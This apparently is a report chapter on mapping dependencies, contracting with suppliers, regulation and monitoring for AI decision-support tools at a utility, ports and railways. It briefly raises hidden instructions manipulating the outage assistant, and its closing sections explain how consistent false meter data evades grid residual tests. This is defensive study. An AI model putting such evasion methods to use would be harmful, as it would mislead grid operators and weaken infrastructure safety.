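### Finding what a tool and its backup share

A long list of entries is hard to check by eye. It becomes easier if engineers treat the map as a graph, a set of points called nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a tool, a supplier, a data feed or a person, and each arrow means "needs". Following the arrows from a tool leads to everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. If *D*(tool) is that set of nodes and *D*(backup) is the set for its backup, the nodes to investigate are those in both:

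shared nodes = *D*(tool) ∩ *D*(backup)

Each shared node is a possible source of common-cause failure. Some will be false alarms, because the arrows alone don't show whether something needs both of its inputs or just one. A forecast stops if it loses either its weather data or its server, but a control room with two telephone lines can still make calls if one fails.

In a removal test, an analyst removes one node from the map, along with everything that cannot work without it, and checks whether the decision still has at least one working source of advice. If it doesn't, that node is a single point of failure. A map with 40 nodes needs 40 trials, plus another 780 to test every pair. A short script can run them all in well under a second.

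The fields in the map can also serve as nodes. If an engineer adds a node for each country and draws an arrow to it from every supplier under its jurisdiction, removing that node simulates an order from the country's government. Engineers can do the same for update channels, login services and buildings. For example, two backups with no supplier in common may still both need an employee to log in through the same Microsoft account.

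People belong in the graph for the same reason. If the only engineer who can start the local copy is also the one who would restore the cloud service, that engineer would have to do both jobs during the same outage.

The graph shows which shared causes contribute to β in the beta-factor model described earlier, but it contains no probabilities, so engineers still have to judge how likely each cause is.

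### Regional Power's hidden supplier

Regional Power has now set up its local copy and bought a second weather feed for it, so the original and the copy use different suppliers. The map below shows what the forecast depends on, with all times measured from 06:00 on a winter morning.

| Need | Main forecast | Local copy | Time to harm | Time to substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather data | Supplier A | Supplier B | 5 hours | 30 minutes |
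| Model | Provider's latest version | Version saved last month | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Host | Cloud provider | Office server | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Login service | Cloud account | Password kept on site | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| Skills | Any of six planners | One engineer | 5 hours | 1 hour; 12 hours if the engineer is away |
| **Station readings (found later)** | **Supplier C, through A** | **Supplier C, through B** | **5 hours** | **2 days** |

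The weather data passed easily on the first version of the map, which did not have the last row. If Supplier A failed, an engineer could switch to Supplier B in half an hour.

The clue to the last row was in the company's own logs, which showed that both feeds had gone blank for the same 40 minutes one night in March. If each feed had one 40-minute gap at a random time in a 30-day month, the two would overlap only if they started within 40 minutes of each other. That would happen by chance in about 80 of 43,200 cases, or once in 540 months, so a shared cause was much more likely than a coincidence.

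When Regional Power asked, both suppliers named the same small firm, Supplier C. It collects readings from thousands of weather stations, removes errors and sells the result. Neither Supplier A nor Supplier B can issue local forecasts without it. Removing Supplier C from the graph therefore removes both weather feeds and both versions of the demand forecast that depend on them. Building a direct link to the original stations would take two days, but only five hours are available.

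A third weather supplier might also turn out to use Supplier C. A cheaper remedy is a form where planners enter tomorrow's temperatures from the national weather service's public forecast. Rehearsals might cut the time to substitute to an hour. If using the form raised the typical forecast error from 200 MW to 300 MW, the company would need to hold more reserves while using it.

The skills row shows another weakness. When the engineer is away, switching to the local copy takes 12 hours, so every row that relies on the copy fails. Training two planners to start the copy would probably help the company more than the second weather feed did.

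### How a port or rail map would differ

At a port, most of the nodes on the map belong to other organisations. The berth-planning tool depends on ship positions, customs messages, pilots, tugs, trucking firms and the railway, and the port may have no contract with several of the providers. The port therefore has to draw the map with these organisations or accept that much of it will be guesswork.

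Free yard space often determines a port's time to harm. Suppose a yard has room for 20,000 containers and holds 16,000. Ships bring 2,500 a day, and trucks and trains normally remove as many. If customs messages stop and staff can release only 500 a day by hand, the yard gains 2,000 containers a day and is full in two days. In a quiet month, with 10,000 containers in the yard, it would take five days to fill. The map should record the formula as well as the answer, so that staff can update the figure each morning.

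On a railway, signalling keeps trains apart whether or not the dispatcher's prediction tool is working, so losing the tool mainly causes delay. Delay can still become serious within hours, because crews reach their legal limit on working time and trains stop wherever they are.

A railway's dependency map also needs to show locations, because the prediction tool, the train radio and the backup telephone may have different suppliers whose cables all run in one trench beside the track. If every locomotive has the same on-board computer, the map should show its software as a single node, since one bad update could stop position reports from the whole fleet. For international lines, the map also needs to include the railway across the border, which may stop sending arrival predictions when relations between the two governments break down.

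### How published methods compare

No published method covers all of this, but an operator can borrow from several.

| Method | Written for | Records | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software bill of materials | Makers, buyers and operators of software | Software components, their makers and versions | People, substitutes, consequences |
| AI bill of materials | Developers and users of AI | Models, training data, data flows, outside services | Hosting jurisdiction, substitutes, times |
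| Consequence-driven engineering | Infrastructure operators | The worst events and the systems behind them | Time available before harm begins |
| Prioritisation principles | Policymakers | Dangerous functions that rely on AI | Individual operators' suppliers |
| EU supplier register | Banks and other financial firms | Contracts, subcontractors, governing law | Services used without a contract |

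#### Lists of ingredients

A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a nested list of the components inside a program. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), written with 17 partner organisations, sets out what an SBOM should contain. Each entry gives a component's name, maker, version and licence, along with a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The 2021 edition covered only top-level components, but the new one also covers everything beneath them, where hidden overlaps tend to be.

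An SBOM is most useful when researchers report a flaw in a component, because an operator can search its SBOMs and quickly find which tools contain that component. According to the guidance, a buyer should also be able to rule out a flaw if the component isn't listed, but this is only safe if the list is complete.

Every software release should come with a new software bill of materials (SBOM), but CISA acknowledges that a cloud provider may change its software so often that the lists could overwhelm both the provider and its customers. Regional Power's assistant is a cloud service of this kind.

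The guidance leaves AI-specific entries to a separate document, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. That document groups the entries into seven clusters and covers where training data came from, which outside services a system calls, and which earlier model a developer adapted. The last entry is useful for shared-node analysis. For example, Regional Power might keep a second language model from another supplier as a standby, but both suppliers might have adapted the same open-weight model. Both models might then miss the same conflict between outage requests or follow the same hidden instruction.

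The G7 elements are voluntary. The group considered an entry for how much an AI system may decide by itself but left it out, partly because countries may deal with autonomy through safety rules. An operator should add that entry so the map shows whether an assistant can approve outages or only summarise them.

#### Working back from consequences

In 2025, Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, published a process that starts with a system's mission and functions and then examines its digital parts. The laboratory developed its better-known method, consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering (CCE), to help utilities withstand sabotage carried out through computers (Oberhaus, 2025, *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*).

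In the four phases of Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE), a team picks the events that would hurt the organisation most, maps the systems behind them, works out what an attacker would need to know, and then tries to make the physical damage impossible. *CCE Phase 1* (Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel, 2020) tells the team to assume from the start that the attacker has access, passwords, expertise and money. The team can then avoid a long argument about likelihood, on which there is rarely good evidence.

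To rank events, the team rates each one 0, 1, 3 or 5 on six criteria and multiplies each rating by a weight:

score = 100 × (sum of weight × rating) ÷ (sum of weight × 5)

In the guide's example, a new power plant lost its control system during a power cut. The oil pumps then failed to start and the steam turbine was badly damaged. Repairs cost $12 million, and the plant lost $30 million in income.

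| Criterion | Weight | Rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area affected | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Duration | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Breadth of attack | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **38 of 70 (54%)** |

Adding up the points can give a deadly event a low total. With these weights, an event that killed several people but did no other harm would score 10 out of 70, or 14 percent. Raising the safety weight to 3, the top of the usual scale, would increase the score only to 20 percent. The guide lets organisations change the weights and criteria, but it would be safer to move any event with the top safety rating to the next phase, whatever its total.

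Two of CCE's ideas transfer well to AI tools. They are to look for chokepoints, such as a gas pipeline that supplies several power stations, and to look for technology that a company has installed everywhere. A utility that buys one brand of controller for every substation simplifies its engineers' work, but an attacker who finds a flaw in that controller can use it at every site, and the utility may not have enough staff to replace every controller.

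CCE's duration criterion measures how long an outage lasts, but an operator also needs to know how long it has before the outage begins. The method discards events that nobody could cause through computers, so Regional Power would have to add sanctions and export orders itself.

#### Deciding where to look first

MITRE's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure* (2023) applies similar reasoning to a whole country. It advises policymakers to narrow their focus from sectors to dangerous functions, and then to the AI used in those functions. It also advises them to decide what level of harm is unacceptable before writing requirements. Rough scenarios are enough, since the aim is only to judge whether the harm could reach that threshold.

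An operator can copy the order of these steps, but the principles offer no template to fill in. They are more useful for identifying dependencies that operators share, which no single operator can see. MITRE suggests watching for general-purpose models that many industries use, because one flaw could affect all of them. Regional Power can find out which model its assistant uses, but not whether the neighbouring utilities that would send it emergency power use the same one.

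#### Registers of suppliers

European banks have to keep a record that comes closer to a dependency map than any of the other methods. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Instructions for completing the register of information* (2024) requires financial firms to list every contract for technology services, the business functions it supports and the law that governs it. Firms number the suppliers in each chain, with the direct supplier as 1, its subcontractor as 2, and so on. They also judge how easily they could replace each service and whether losing it would have a low, medium or high impact.

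The full register also includes alternative suppliers and a recovery time for each function. But the firm sets the recovery time itself as a target, and a four-hour target is not evidence that anyone can meet it.

According to the *Final report on draft ITS on Register of Information* (2024) by the EU's three financial supervisors (the ESAs), firms have to report their subcontractors and risk assessments only for services that support critical or important functions. This is a sensible way to limit the reporting burden, but a firm that misjudges a function as unimportant may not find out which subcontractors it depends on.

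For a power company, a register built from contracts would again leave out free public data.

Regulators can combine such registers to find suppliers that many firms share. In November 2025 the EU's financial supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neighbouring utilities could do the same on a small scale by comparing only the names of their suppliers.

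### Where the method breaks down

#### AI that arrives in an update

A dependency map will not include AI features that manufacturers add after it is made. CISA and ASD's ACSC report that some operational technology (OT) devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. They advise operators to ask manufacturers for a software bill of materials (SBOM), the location of any models, and a way to turn AI features off.

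The manufacturer may not answer an operator's questions, so the operator can also record which outside addresses each device normally contacts and investigate any new ones that appear after an update. This would detect a feature that sends data to a cloud model, but not a small model that runs entirely inside the device. A model of that kind is less of a worry for continuity but can still give bad advice.

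#### Suppliers who won't name their suppliers

Some suppliers don't know who supplies their own suppliers, and others know but won't say. CISA asks anyone producing a software bill of materials (SBOM) to state which is the case, and the same distinction is useful in a dependency map. A supplier that withholds a name may disclose it under a confidentiality agreement, while one that doesn't know the name doesn't understand its own supply chain well enough.

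Until the operator knows where each tool is hosted, the cautious choice is to treat all unknown hosts as the same host. If Regional Power doesn't know where its main and standby language models run, it should assume that one data-centre failure would stop both. Applying this rule to every entry would make almost any backup look worthless, so it makes more sense to start with the entries where time to harm is short and press those suppliers for answers.

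Small operators have little power to demand such answers. Volunteers in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* (2026), which runs until 10 December, plan to list the suppliers shared by the most important services and draft questions for operators to ask them. They are also examining whether these operators can use SBOMs in practice. One of their suggestions, a "Day Without Internet" drill, would test a map directly, because anything that stops unexpectedly has a dependency the map left out.

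#### Maps that go out of date

If each of a map's 40 entries has a 2 percent chance of changing in any month, the expected number that have changed after six months is 40 × (1 − 0.98⁶), or between four and five. The chance that the whole map is still correct is 0.98²⁴⁰, which is less than 1 percent.

An annual review is therefore too slow for the entries that matter most. It is better to update entries after events such as a software release, a new contract or an engineer leaving. Regional Power could also check its five shortest times to harm every month and leave the rest for the annual review.

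#### A map worth stealing

A good dependency map would save an attacker months of work because it lists the decisions that can't wait, the supplier that both backups share and the number of hours before harm begins. The Volt Typhoon intruders at Littleton sought similar material. Freeman and colleagues call for a data protection plan before a team collects anything, and warn that harmless facts can become sensitive when combined. A list of every supplier whose failure would stop the forecast should therefore be kept confidential, even if the suppliers' names are public.

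The company can divide the map, since planners need the substitutes and times, network engineers need the addresses and login details, and very few people need both. Staff should also be careful how they draw it, because pasting the company's contracts and network diagrams into a public chatbot gives those documents to another supplier.

Too much secrecy can keep staff from reaching the map when their systems are down, which is when they need it most. If Regional Power kept its only copy on the cloud service that had failed, or behind a login that no longer worked, nobody could look up the substitute. A printed copy of the substitutes and times, locked in the control room and replaced after each update, needs no login and is hard to steal from abroad.

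## Assurance guidance, supplier contracts and binding rules

After drawing its map, Regional Power still has questions for its suppliers, such as where a model runs and who can change it. Suppliers have to answer only if a contract or law requires it. Governments have published advice on what to ask for, but most of it has no legal force. Regulators wrote most of the binding rules before control rooms began using language models.

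### The joint guidance of December 2025

Nine cyber agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and its Australian counterpart, have published advice specifically on AI in OT. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) has four principles:

1. Understand AI, including how it fails, how developers should secure it and what staff need to learn.
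2. Consider whether AI suits the task, and what it would mean for data, suppliers and existing equipment.
3. Establish governance and assurance, which means deciding who is accountable and testing the tool.
4. Build in oversight and a safe way to fail, such as a return to conventional software or manual work.

Under the second principle, an operator should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. For example, a database search that lists every outage request for the same line might catch many of Regional Power's conflicts without a language model.

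The agencies illustrate this step with an invented company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company will judge the tool a success if downtime falls by 25 percent and maintenance costs fall by 15 percent. Operators have reason to be wary of copying this example, because the only risk it includes is that staff might replace equipment too early, although a missed failure would usually cost far more. The company also wants false alarms to be rare but sets no numerical target for them.

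CISA recommends that operators test a tool in stages, starting on separate test equipment that need only roughly imitate the real system. Operators then move to a more realistic copy, which may include real controllers, before further tests in live operations. They should also decide in advance how poor the tool's output must get before staff return to a method without AI. The agencies don't specify how much testing is enough. Regional Power could require a new forecast to match the old one's accuracy over a whole past winter before any planner sees it.

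The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT because they can invent plausible answers. Safety here means physical safety, so an operator may still use a language model to write summaries. The boundary is hard to draw in practice, because a coordinator who approves an outage after reading only the assistant's summary has formally made the decision, but has seen only the facts included in the summary. Regional Power could apply the advice more strictly by having coordinators read the original request whenever it affects a hospital or a crew near live equipment.

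The agencies acknowledge that international technical standards for AI mostly suit office systems rather than OT. They also leave open whether tools that explain a model's reasoning are good enough for OT.

### Turning supplier demands into contract terms

The guidance is voluntary, so an operator that wants to hold a supplier to it needs a contract. The periods below are suggestions.

| Term | What the contract could require | How Regional Power could check |
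|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of embedded AI | A list of every AI feature, its model and where the model runs, updated with each release | Compare the list with the outside addresses the product contacts |
| Notice of model changes | 30 days' warning of any change to the model, its instructions or its data sources | Run both versions on past cases |
| Operation without the supplier's cloud | Core functions that work for 90 days with no outside connection, including licence checks | Disconnect the product on a quiet day |
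| Right to disable AI | A switch for each AI feature that only the operator controls | Turn the features off, and look again after each update |
| Notice of known faults | A warning within 24 hours of evidence, from any customer, that the AI can give wrong advice | Compare notes with other customers |

The agencies' list of supplier demands covers four of these terms but not notice of model changes. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* explains why operators also need such notice. A supplier may switch on a new feature in a product that a utility approved two years earlier, or update a model in a way that changes the recommendations operators see. Either change may bypass the utility's approval process.

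The contract should let Regional Power test a new forecast on past data, as well as requiring notice of the change, because a month of live use is too short to judge it. If the old version misses by 200 MW on average, its average over 30 days will typically vary by about 28 MW through chance alone, assuming that errors follow a bell curve and each day is independent. A new version with a true average miss of 230 MW could therefore pass as normal. Running it on 270 days from three past winters would cut the chance variation to about 9 MW. The contract should also make the supplier disclose whether it trained the new version on those days, because training on them would make the results look better than they should.

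A clause on faults needs careful wording because wrong advice does not always come from a security flaw. Suppose another utility finds that the forecast runs low whenever the temperature falls below −15°C. No attacker is involved, so a clause that covers only security vulnerabilities would not require the supplier to tell Regional Power.

Regional Power's only contract for the outage assistant is with the integrator. Pillsbury, a law firm, reads the joint guidance as calling for a clear division of duties among owners, vendors and integrators. To keep its promises to Regional Power, the integrator would have to obtain the same promises from the model's developer. Regional Power should also forbid its suppliers to train models on its operating data without permission, because a model can retain patterns from that data long after the company has deleted it.

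Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, warns that a fall in the AI market could make tools or their data unavailable overnight, and urges operators to ask what continuity commitments they have. But a bankrupt supplier can neither keep its service running nor pay a penalty, so some commitments would be of little use when an operator most needs them. Regional Power already has a local copy of its forecast. For a tool it cannot host itself, the contract could require an independent agent to hold a copy and release it if the supplier fails.

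Compensation may also be far smaller than the loss. Suppose Regional Power pays $200,000 a year for its forecast, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. If a bad forecast led the company to cut off 250 MW of demand for two hours, customers would go without 500 MWh. At an assumed cost of $10,000 per MWh, they would lose $5 million, or 25 times the limit.

### An assurance case for the outage assistant

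An assurance case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is good enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for offshore oil platforms, railways and nuclear plants. Regional Power could write a short one for its outage assistant.

| Part | Regional Power's version |
|---|---|
| Claim | Relying on the assistant's summaries will lead coordinators to miss no more than two conflicts a year |
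| Argument | The assistant seldom misses a conflict, and contingency screening catches most of those it does miss |
| Evidence | The assistant found all 300 known conflicts in a set of old requests; nine in ten past conflicts would have shown up in screening |
| What would refute it | More misses than expected in a monthly check of original requests; a hidden instruction that works; a change of model without new tests |

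An assistant that finds all 300 conflicts in a test may still miss some in use. If its true miss rate were 1 percent, it would still get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The company should therefore plan for a miss rate of up to about 1 percent. If 5 percent of the company's 60 daily requests contain a conflict, or about 1,100 a year, the assistant could miss 11 of them. Screening would catch all but about one of those, so the evidence supports the claim.

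A perfect score on only 50 conflicts would not have been enough, because the true miss rate could still have been nearly 6 percent. That would mean about 64 missed conflicts a year, and screening would fail to catch about six of them.

The score also does not measure how the assistant handles hostile text, because honest contractors wrote all the old requests. Adding more of those requests would not fix this. The company would need to test hostile text separately or narrow its claim.

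Assurance cases go wrong when the people writing them assume their conclusion from the start. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 aboard died. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that its safety case had missed the danger, partly because those who prepared it assumed the Nimrod was already safe. Regional Power could guard against this by asking someone who had no part in choosing the assistant to write the last row of the table.

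### Which rules are binding

| Measure | Legal force in December 2026 | What it means for decision tools |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance on AI in OT | Voluntary | Addresses them directly |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | Offers a general method for managing risk |
| NERC's security standards | Binding on companies that run the high-voltage grid | Cover access, changes and suppliers for systems in scope |
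| New York's AI inventory order | Binding on 12 utilities | Requires a report on every use of AI |
| US order on foreign grid equipment | Binding, with details still to come | Could restrict foreign software and remote access |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law, but with a delayed start | Cover some safety-related tools |

#### The North American grid standards

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. In the United States, they become mandatory once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The security standards, called Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP), set results for companies to achieve without prescribing a technology, according to a FERC notice (2026).

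None of the CIP standards is specifically about AI. Whether they apply to a tool depends largely on NERC's definition, which covers equipment whose loss or misuse would harm the grid within 15 minutes. Having a backup does not exempt the equipment. Real-time contingency screening could easily meet that definition. Regional Power's day-ahead forecast probably would not, because its time to harm is five hours.

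The supply-chain standard, CIP-013, applies to the more important systems within scope. It requires utilities to plan how they will be notified of suppliers' security incidents and known vulnerabilities, check that software is genuine, and control suppliers' remote access, but it does not regulate the terms a supplier accepts. CIP-010 requires utilities to record the approved configuration of their systems and control changes to it. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on these standards, points out that a supplier's model update can alter a tool's behaviour without changing anything in that record.

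A 2024 NERC white paper discussed AI in real-time grid operations but set no requirements. Audits in which NERC staff took part have since given the clearest sign of how regulators will treat AI tools. Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* summarises FERC staff's October report on the audits. Auditors found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks that fall under the CIP standards. Companies generally controlled the tools but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and sensitive information. FERC staff treated this as a matter for CIP-004, which governs who may have such access but does not make the tools' forecasts or summaries more accurate.

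The same audits found a problem that could recur with AI suppliers. Outside firms were controlling several companies' generators from one place. Each company rated its own systems as low-impact, although together they met the criteria for the stricter medium-impact category. Similarly, a forecasting service used by 20 small utilities could matter more to the grid than any one utility's assessment suggests. FERC's audits the year before also dealt with suppliers, and Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists checks on third parties' compliance work and on cloud services among the lessons.

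The standards are still changing. MRO's *CMEP Track Day 1* (2026) lists two sets that FERC approved in March 2026, one on virtual machines and one on basic protection for low-impact systems. Ampyx Cyber's *The FERC Order and the Real Compliance Timeline* reports that in August FERC approved CIP-015-2, which covers monitoring traffic inside utilities' networks. CIP-013 is likely to change too, because FERC ordered NERC in September 2025 to strengthen the supply-chain standards.

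#### Other US measures

The standards agency NIST writes voluntary guidance. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, describes how organisations can govern, map, measure and manage AI risks. In December 2025 NIST released a draft companion on AI and cybersecurity, and in April 2026 it outlined plans for a version of the framework for critical infrastructure. A customer or regulator can make this guidance binding by writing it into a contract or an order.

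According to Ampyx Cyber's *New York Utility AI Inventory Order*, the state has ordered 12 electric, gas and water utilities to report all their uses of AI, and how they govern them, by 16 November 2026. The order does not set a safety standard, but the regulator could use the reports to see which suppliers the utilities share.

An executive order of 26 August 2026 could force some operators to replace equipment or software. It declares a national emergency over foreign-produced equipment for the high-voltage grid, and Ampyx Cyber's *Bulk-Power System Executive Order 2026* notes that it also covers software and suppliers' remote access. Equipment already installed is not exempt. The Department of Energy took comments until 9 October on how to treat installed equipment and how to define "foreign-produced", according to Ampyx Cyber's *EO 14421 RFI*. Until the department decides, a utility can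 use its dependency map to find the products most likely to be affected.

The CIP standards do not cover ports. US ports come under a Coast Guard rule that took effect in July 2025 and requires cybersecurity plans by July 2027.

#### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk AI systems includes safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Developers of these systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep technical records and design for human oversight. Companies that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, keep logs for at least six months and report serious incidents.

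These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the supporting technical standards were not ready. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

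Many decision-support tools may never come under the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. For infrastructure, those duties apply to safety components, which directly protect people, property or the infrastructure itself. The Act's introductory text gives water pressure monitoring as an example. A model that warns of a dangerous overload might therefore qualify, but a demand forecast that helps planners schedule power plants probably would not. Port planning tools are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the EU leaves AI in trains and aircraft mainly to its rail and aviation safety laws.

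The EU's NIS2 Directive, which member states put into national law, requires large power and transport companies to manage security risks from suppliers and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident.

### The dispute over mandates

Pendleton and colleagues argue that governments and companies should act before AI becomes too costly to change. They cite the precedent of utilities, which began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. They also expect AI to displace workers, which would leave fewer people able to step in when a tool fails. They think the huge sums now going into AI can cover the cost of making it resilient. The internet precedent is a good reason to start early, though it does not show whether the pressure to act should come from laws or contracts. A manual fallback is also easier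 to preserve while the people who know the work are still employed.

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. The coalition is an industry group whose members include makers of OT security products, and its report draws on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, writes that the coalition wants stronger secure-by-design requirements, protection for old systems that nobody can patch, and more money for poorer operators. The coalition is mainly concerned with attackers who use AI, so only some of its proposals bear on the reliability of operators' own tools.

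A month earlier, the coalition had asked CISA for a binding directive on OT in federal civilian agencies. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports the coalition's main evidence, a government audit that found only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met a White House requirement to list their networked OT and similar devices by September 2024. The coalition's director concluded that "guidance alone hasn't closed that gap". But the agencies were already required to list these devices, so the figure is a better argument for enforcement than for new rules. The directive would not bind private companies, although the coalition thinks it would influence what they consider good practice.

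Lee addresses operators rather than lawmakers. Lee wants operators to monitor their OT networks before adding AI, to test AI as rigorously as control systems, and to stay able to work without it. In data from Lee's company, Dragos, industrial organisations with comprehensive monitoring detected and contained ransomware in an average of five days, compared with 42 across the industry. Dragos sells such monitoring, and companies that can afford it probably have larger security teams, so monitoring may not explain the whole difference. Monitoring before adding AI still makes sense, because engineers can compare an AI tool's effects with normal operations only if they recorded normal operations before introducing the tool.

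Cost is the most common objection to mandates. PolicyRisk reports FERC's estimate that the CIP standards require 833,369 hours of paperwork a year, at a cost of $64.4 million. Across 1,492 companies, that averages about 560 hours and $43,000 each. This is a small burden for a large utility, but a small utility facing the average would need more than a quarter of one employee's working year, not counting any equipment it had to buy. Reporting duties can also overlap. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes how a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

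Rules also change more slowly than software. In 2016, NERC opened the project that led to the new standards on virtual machines, and FERC approved them ten years later. A rule about how to test today's language models could be obsolete before it took effect. Regulators can reduce this problem by specifying results instead of methods, as the CIP standards do, but auditors then have more to interpret.

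Small operators may lack the staff and money to comply. Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that rules designed for rich companies can drive small providers out of a market, leaving everyone dependent on fewer suppliers. He also warns that there are too few qualified independent assessors. The shortage affects incentives as well as mandates, since most proposed incentives rely on the same assessors. John Strand, who owns a security firm, told The IT Nerd that some old systems cannot easily be replaced, or even isolated, without serious operational problems, and that people who write standards often overlook this.

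These objections are weaker when the duty falls on suppliers. If 200 utilities each spent 40 hours asking one supplier where its model runs and what has changed, that would take 8,000 hours in total, while the supplier could publish the answers once. A law requiring suppliers to disclose embedded AI, model changes and known faults would also help small operators that cannot negotiate those terms themselves. It would not go out of date quickly because it would not depend on how a model works. Requiring independent tests of every tool is harder to justify while assessors are scarce. Regulators could start with tools whose failure would cause harm before a substitute was ready.

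## Monitoring inputs, advice and use

A contract can require a supplier to report the faults it knows about, but Regional Power also has to find unreported ones. When its weather feed reads 2 degrees too warm, the company takes almost seven hours to fix the problem, and six of those hours pass before anyone notices it. To shorten that delay, staff can monitor the data going into a tool, the advice coming out and what people do with that advice.

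There is no settled method for monitoring the inputs, advice and use of AI decision-support tools. NIST held three workshops with practitioners in 2025, and *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI after deployment. Grid operators start with an advantage, because engineers have tested grid measurements for bad data since the 1970s.

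### The residual test

A meter's residual is the difference between its reading and the value that state estimation calculates for it. To test a whole set of readings, software divides each residual by the meter's expected error, squares the result and adds up the squares:

J = Σ ((measured − estimated) ÷ expected error)²

If the meters have only ordinary random errors, J follows a chi-squared distribution whose average is the number of measurements minus the number of unknowns. The software raises an alarm when J passes a threshold that such errors alone would exceed only rarely, such as 1 percent of the time.

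The substation described earlier has 100 MW flowing in and 60 MW and 40 MW flowing out. It has three readings but only two unknowns, because the inflow must equal the two outflows combined. That leaves one spare measurement, for which the 1 percent threshold for J is 6.6. If each meter has an expected error of 2 MW and a forger changes the 60 MW reading to 80 MW, the measured outflows exceed the inflow by 20 MW. The estimate spreads this difference evenly, leaving a residual of about 6.7 MW on each meter, so J = 3 × (6.67 ÷ 2)² ≈ 33. The test raises an alarm, but it can't identify which meter is wrong because the three residuals are equal.

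Small forgeries can pass. A disagreement of 8 MW would give a J of only 5.3.

Larger false readings can also pass the test if they are consistent with one another. If the forger also changes the inflow reading to 120 MW, the three readings balance and J falls to zero. The test compares readings with one another and with the grid model, so it can't detect false readings that together describe a possible state of the grid. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) sets out the algebra behind this, which holds for a grid of any size.

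An independent measurement makes it harder for a forger to keep the readings consistent. Suppose a neighbouring utility has its own meter at the far end of the 60 MW line, and it still reads 60 MW. Ignoring line losses, J rises from zero to 60, well above the threshold of 9.2 for two spare measurements. The forger would also have to alter a meter in another company's network. But if both readings reach the control room through one gateway, an intruder in that gateway can change both, and the second meter adds very little protection.

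### What recent detectors caught and missed

*Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) tested consistent false data on a simulated 14-node grid with 72 measurements and 27 unknowns. The attacker knew the whole grid model. The false data shifted one voltage angle by 4 degrees, yet J averaged 43.6 with and without the attack, and the standard tests raised no alarm.

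An attacker with partial knowledge did worse than one who crudely changed a single reading, because the larger forgery contained more contradictions.

The researchers then tried two tests that use the grid's history. A trend test predicts the next estimate from recent ones and adds up the prediction errors. A pattern test learns how voltages and angles normally move together as demand changes, and measures how far a new estimate departs from that pattern. The researchers set a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent for both. The table shows the share of 50 simulated attacks that each test detected, by how gradually the attacker introduced the false data.

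| Change per time step | Trend test, 14 nodes | Pattern test, 14 nodes | Trend test, 118 nodes | Pattern test, 118 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 degrees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05 degrees | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02 degrees | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |

The trend test misses slow changes because it keeps updating its baseline, so the false data gradually becomes part of that baseline. The pattern test has a fixed baseline, so the speed of the change matters much less. It still missed half of the slowest attacks on the larger grid, and Hoque and colleagues have not established why.

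Some false data can be detected because it contains too little random error. In *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, Liu, Wu and Liu (2026) studied forged readings that neural networks generated from past data. The networks reproduced the regular patterns in the data but little of the random meter error, so the median J was 4 to 44 times lower than normal. The standard test checks only for a high J and caught at most 5 percent of these forgeries. A test that also flagged a low J caught 89 to 99 percent, with a false alarm rate of about 4 percent.

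Control rooms already calculate J, so adding the second threshold would take almost no extra work. Relying on it alone would be a mistake, because detection fell to between 70 and 88 percent when meter errors were correlated or did not follow a bell curve, and the study did not cover attackers who adapt to the test.

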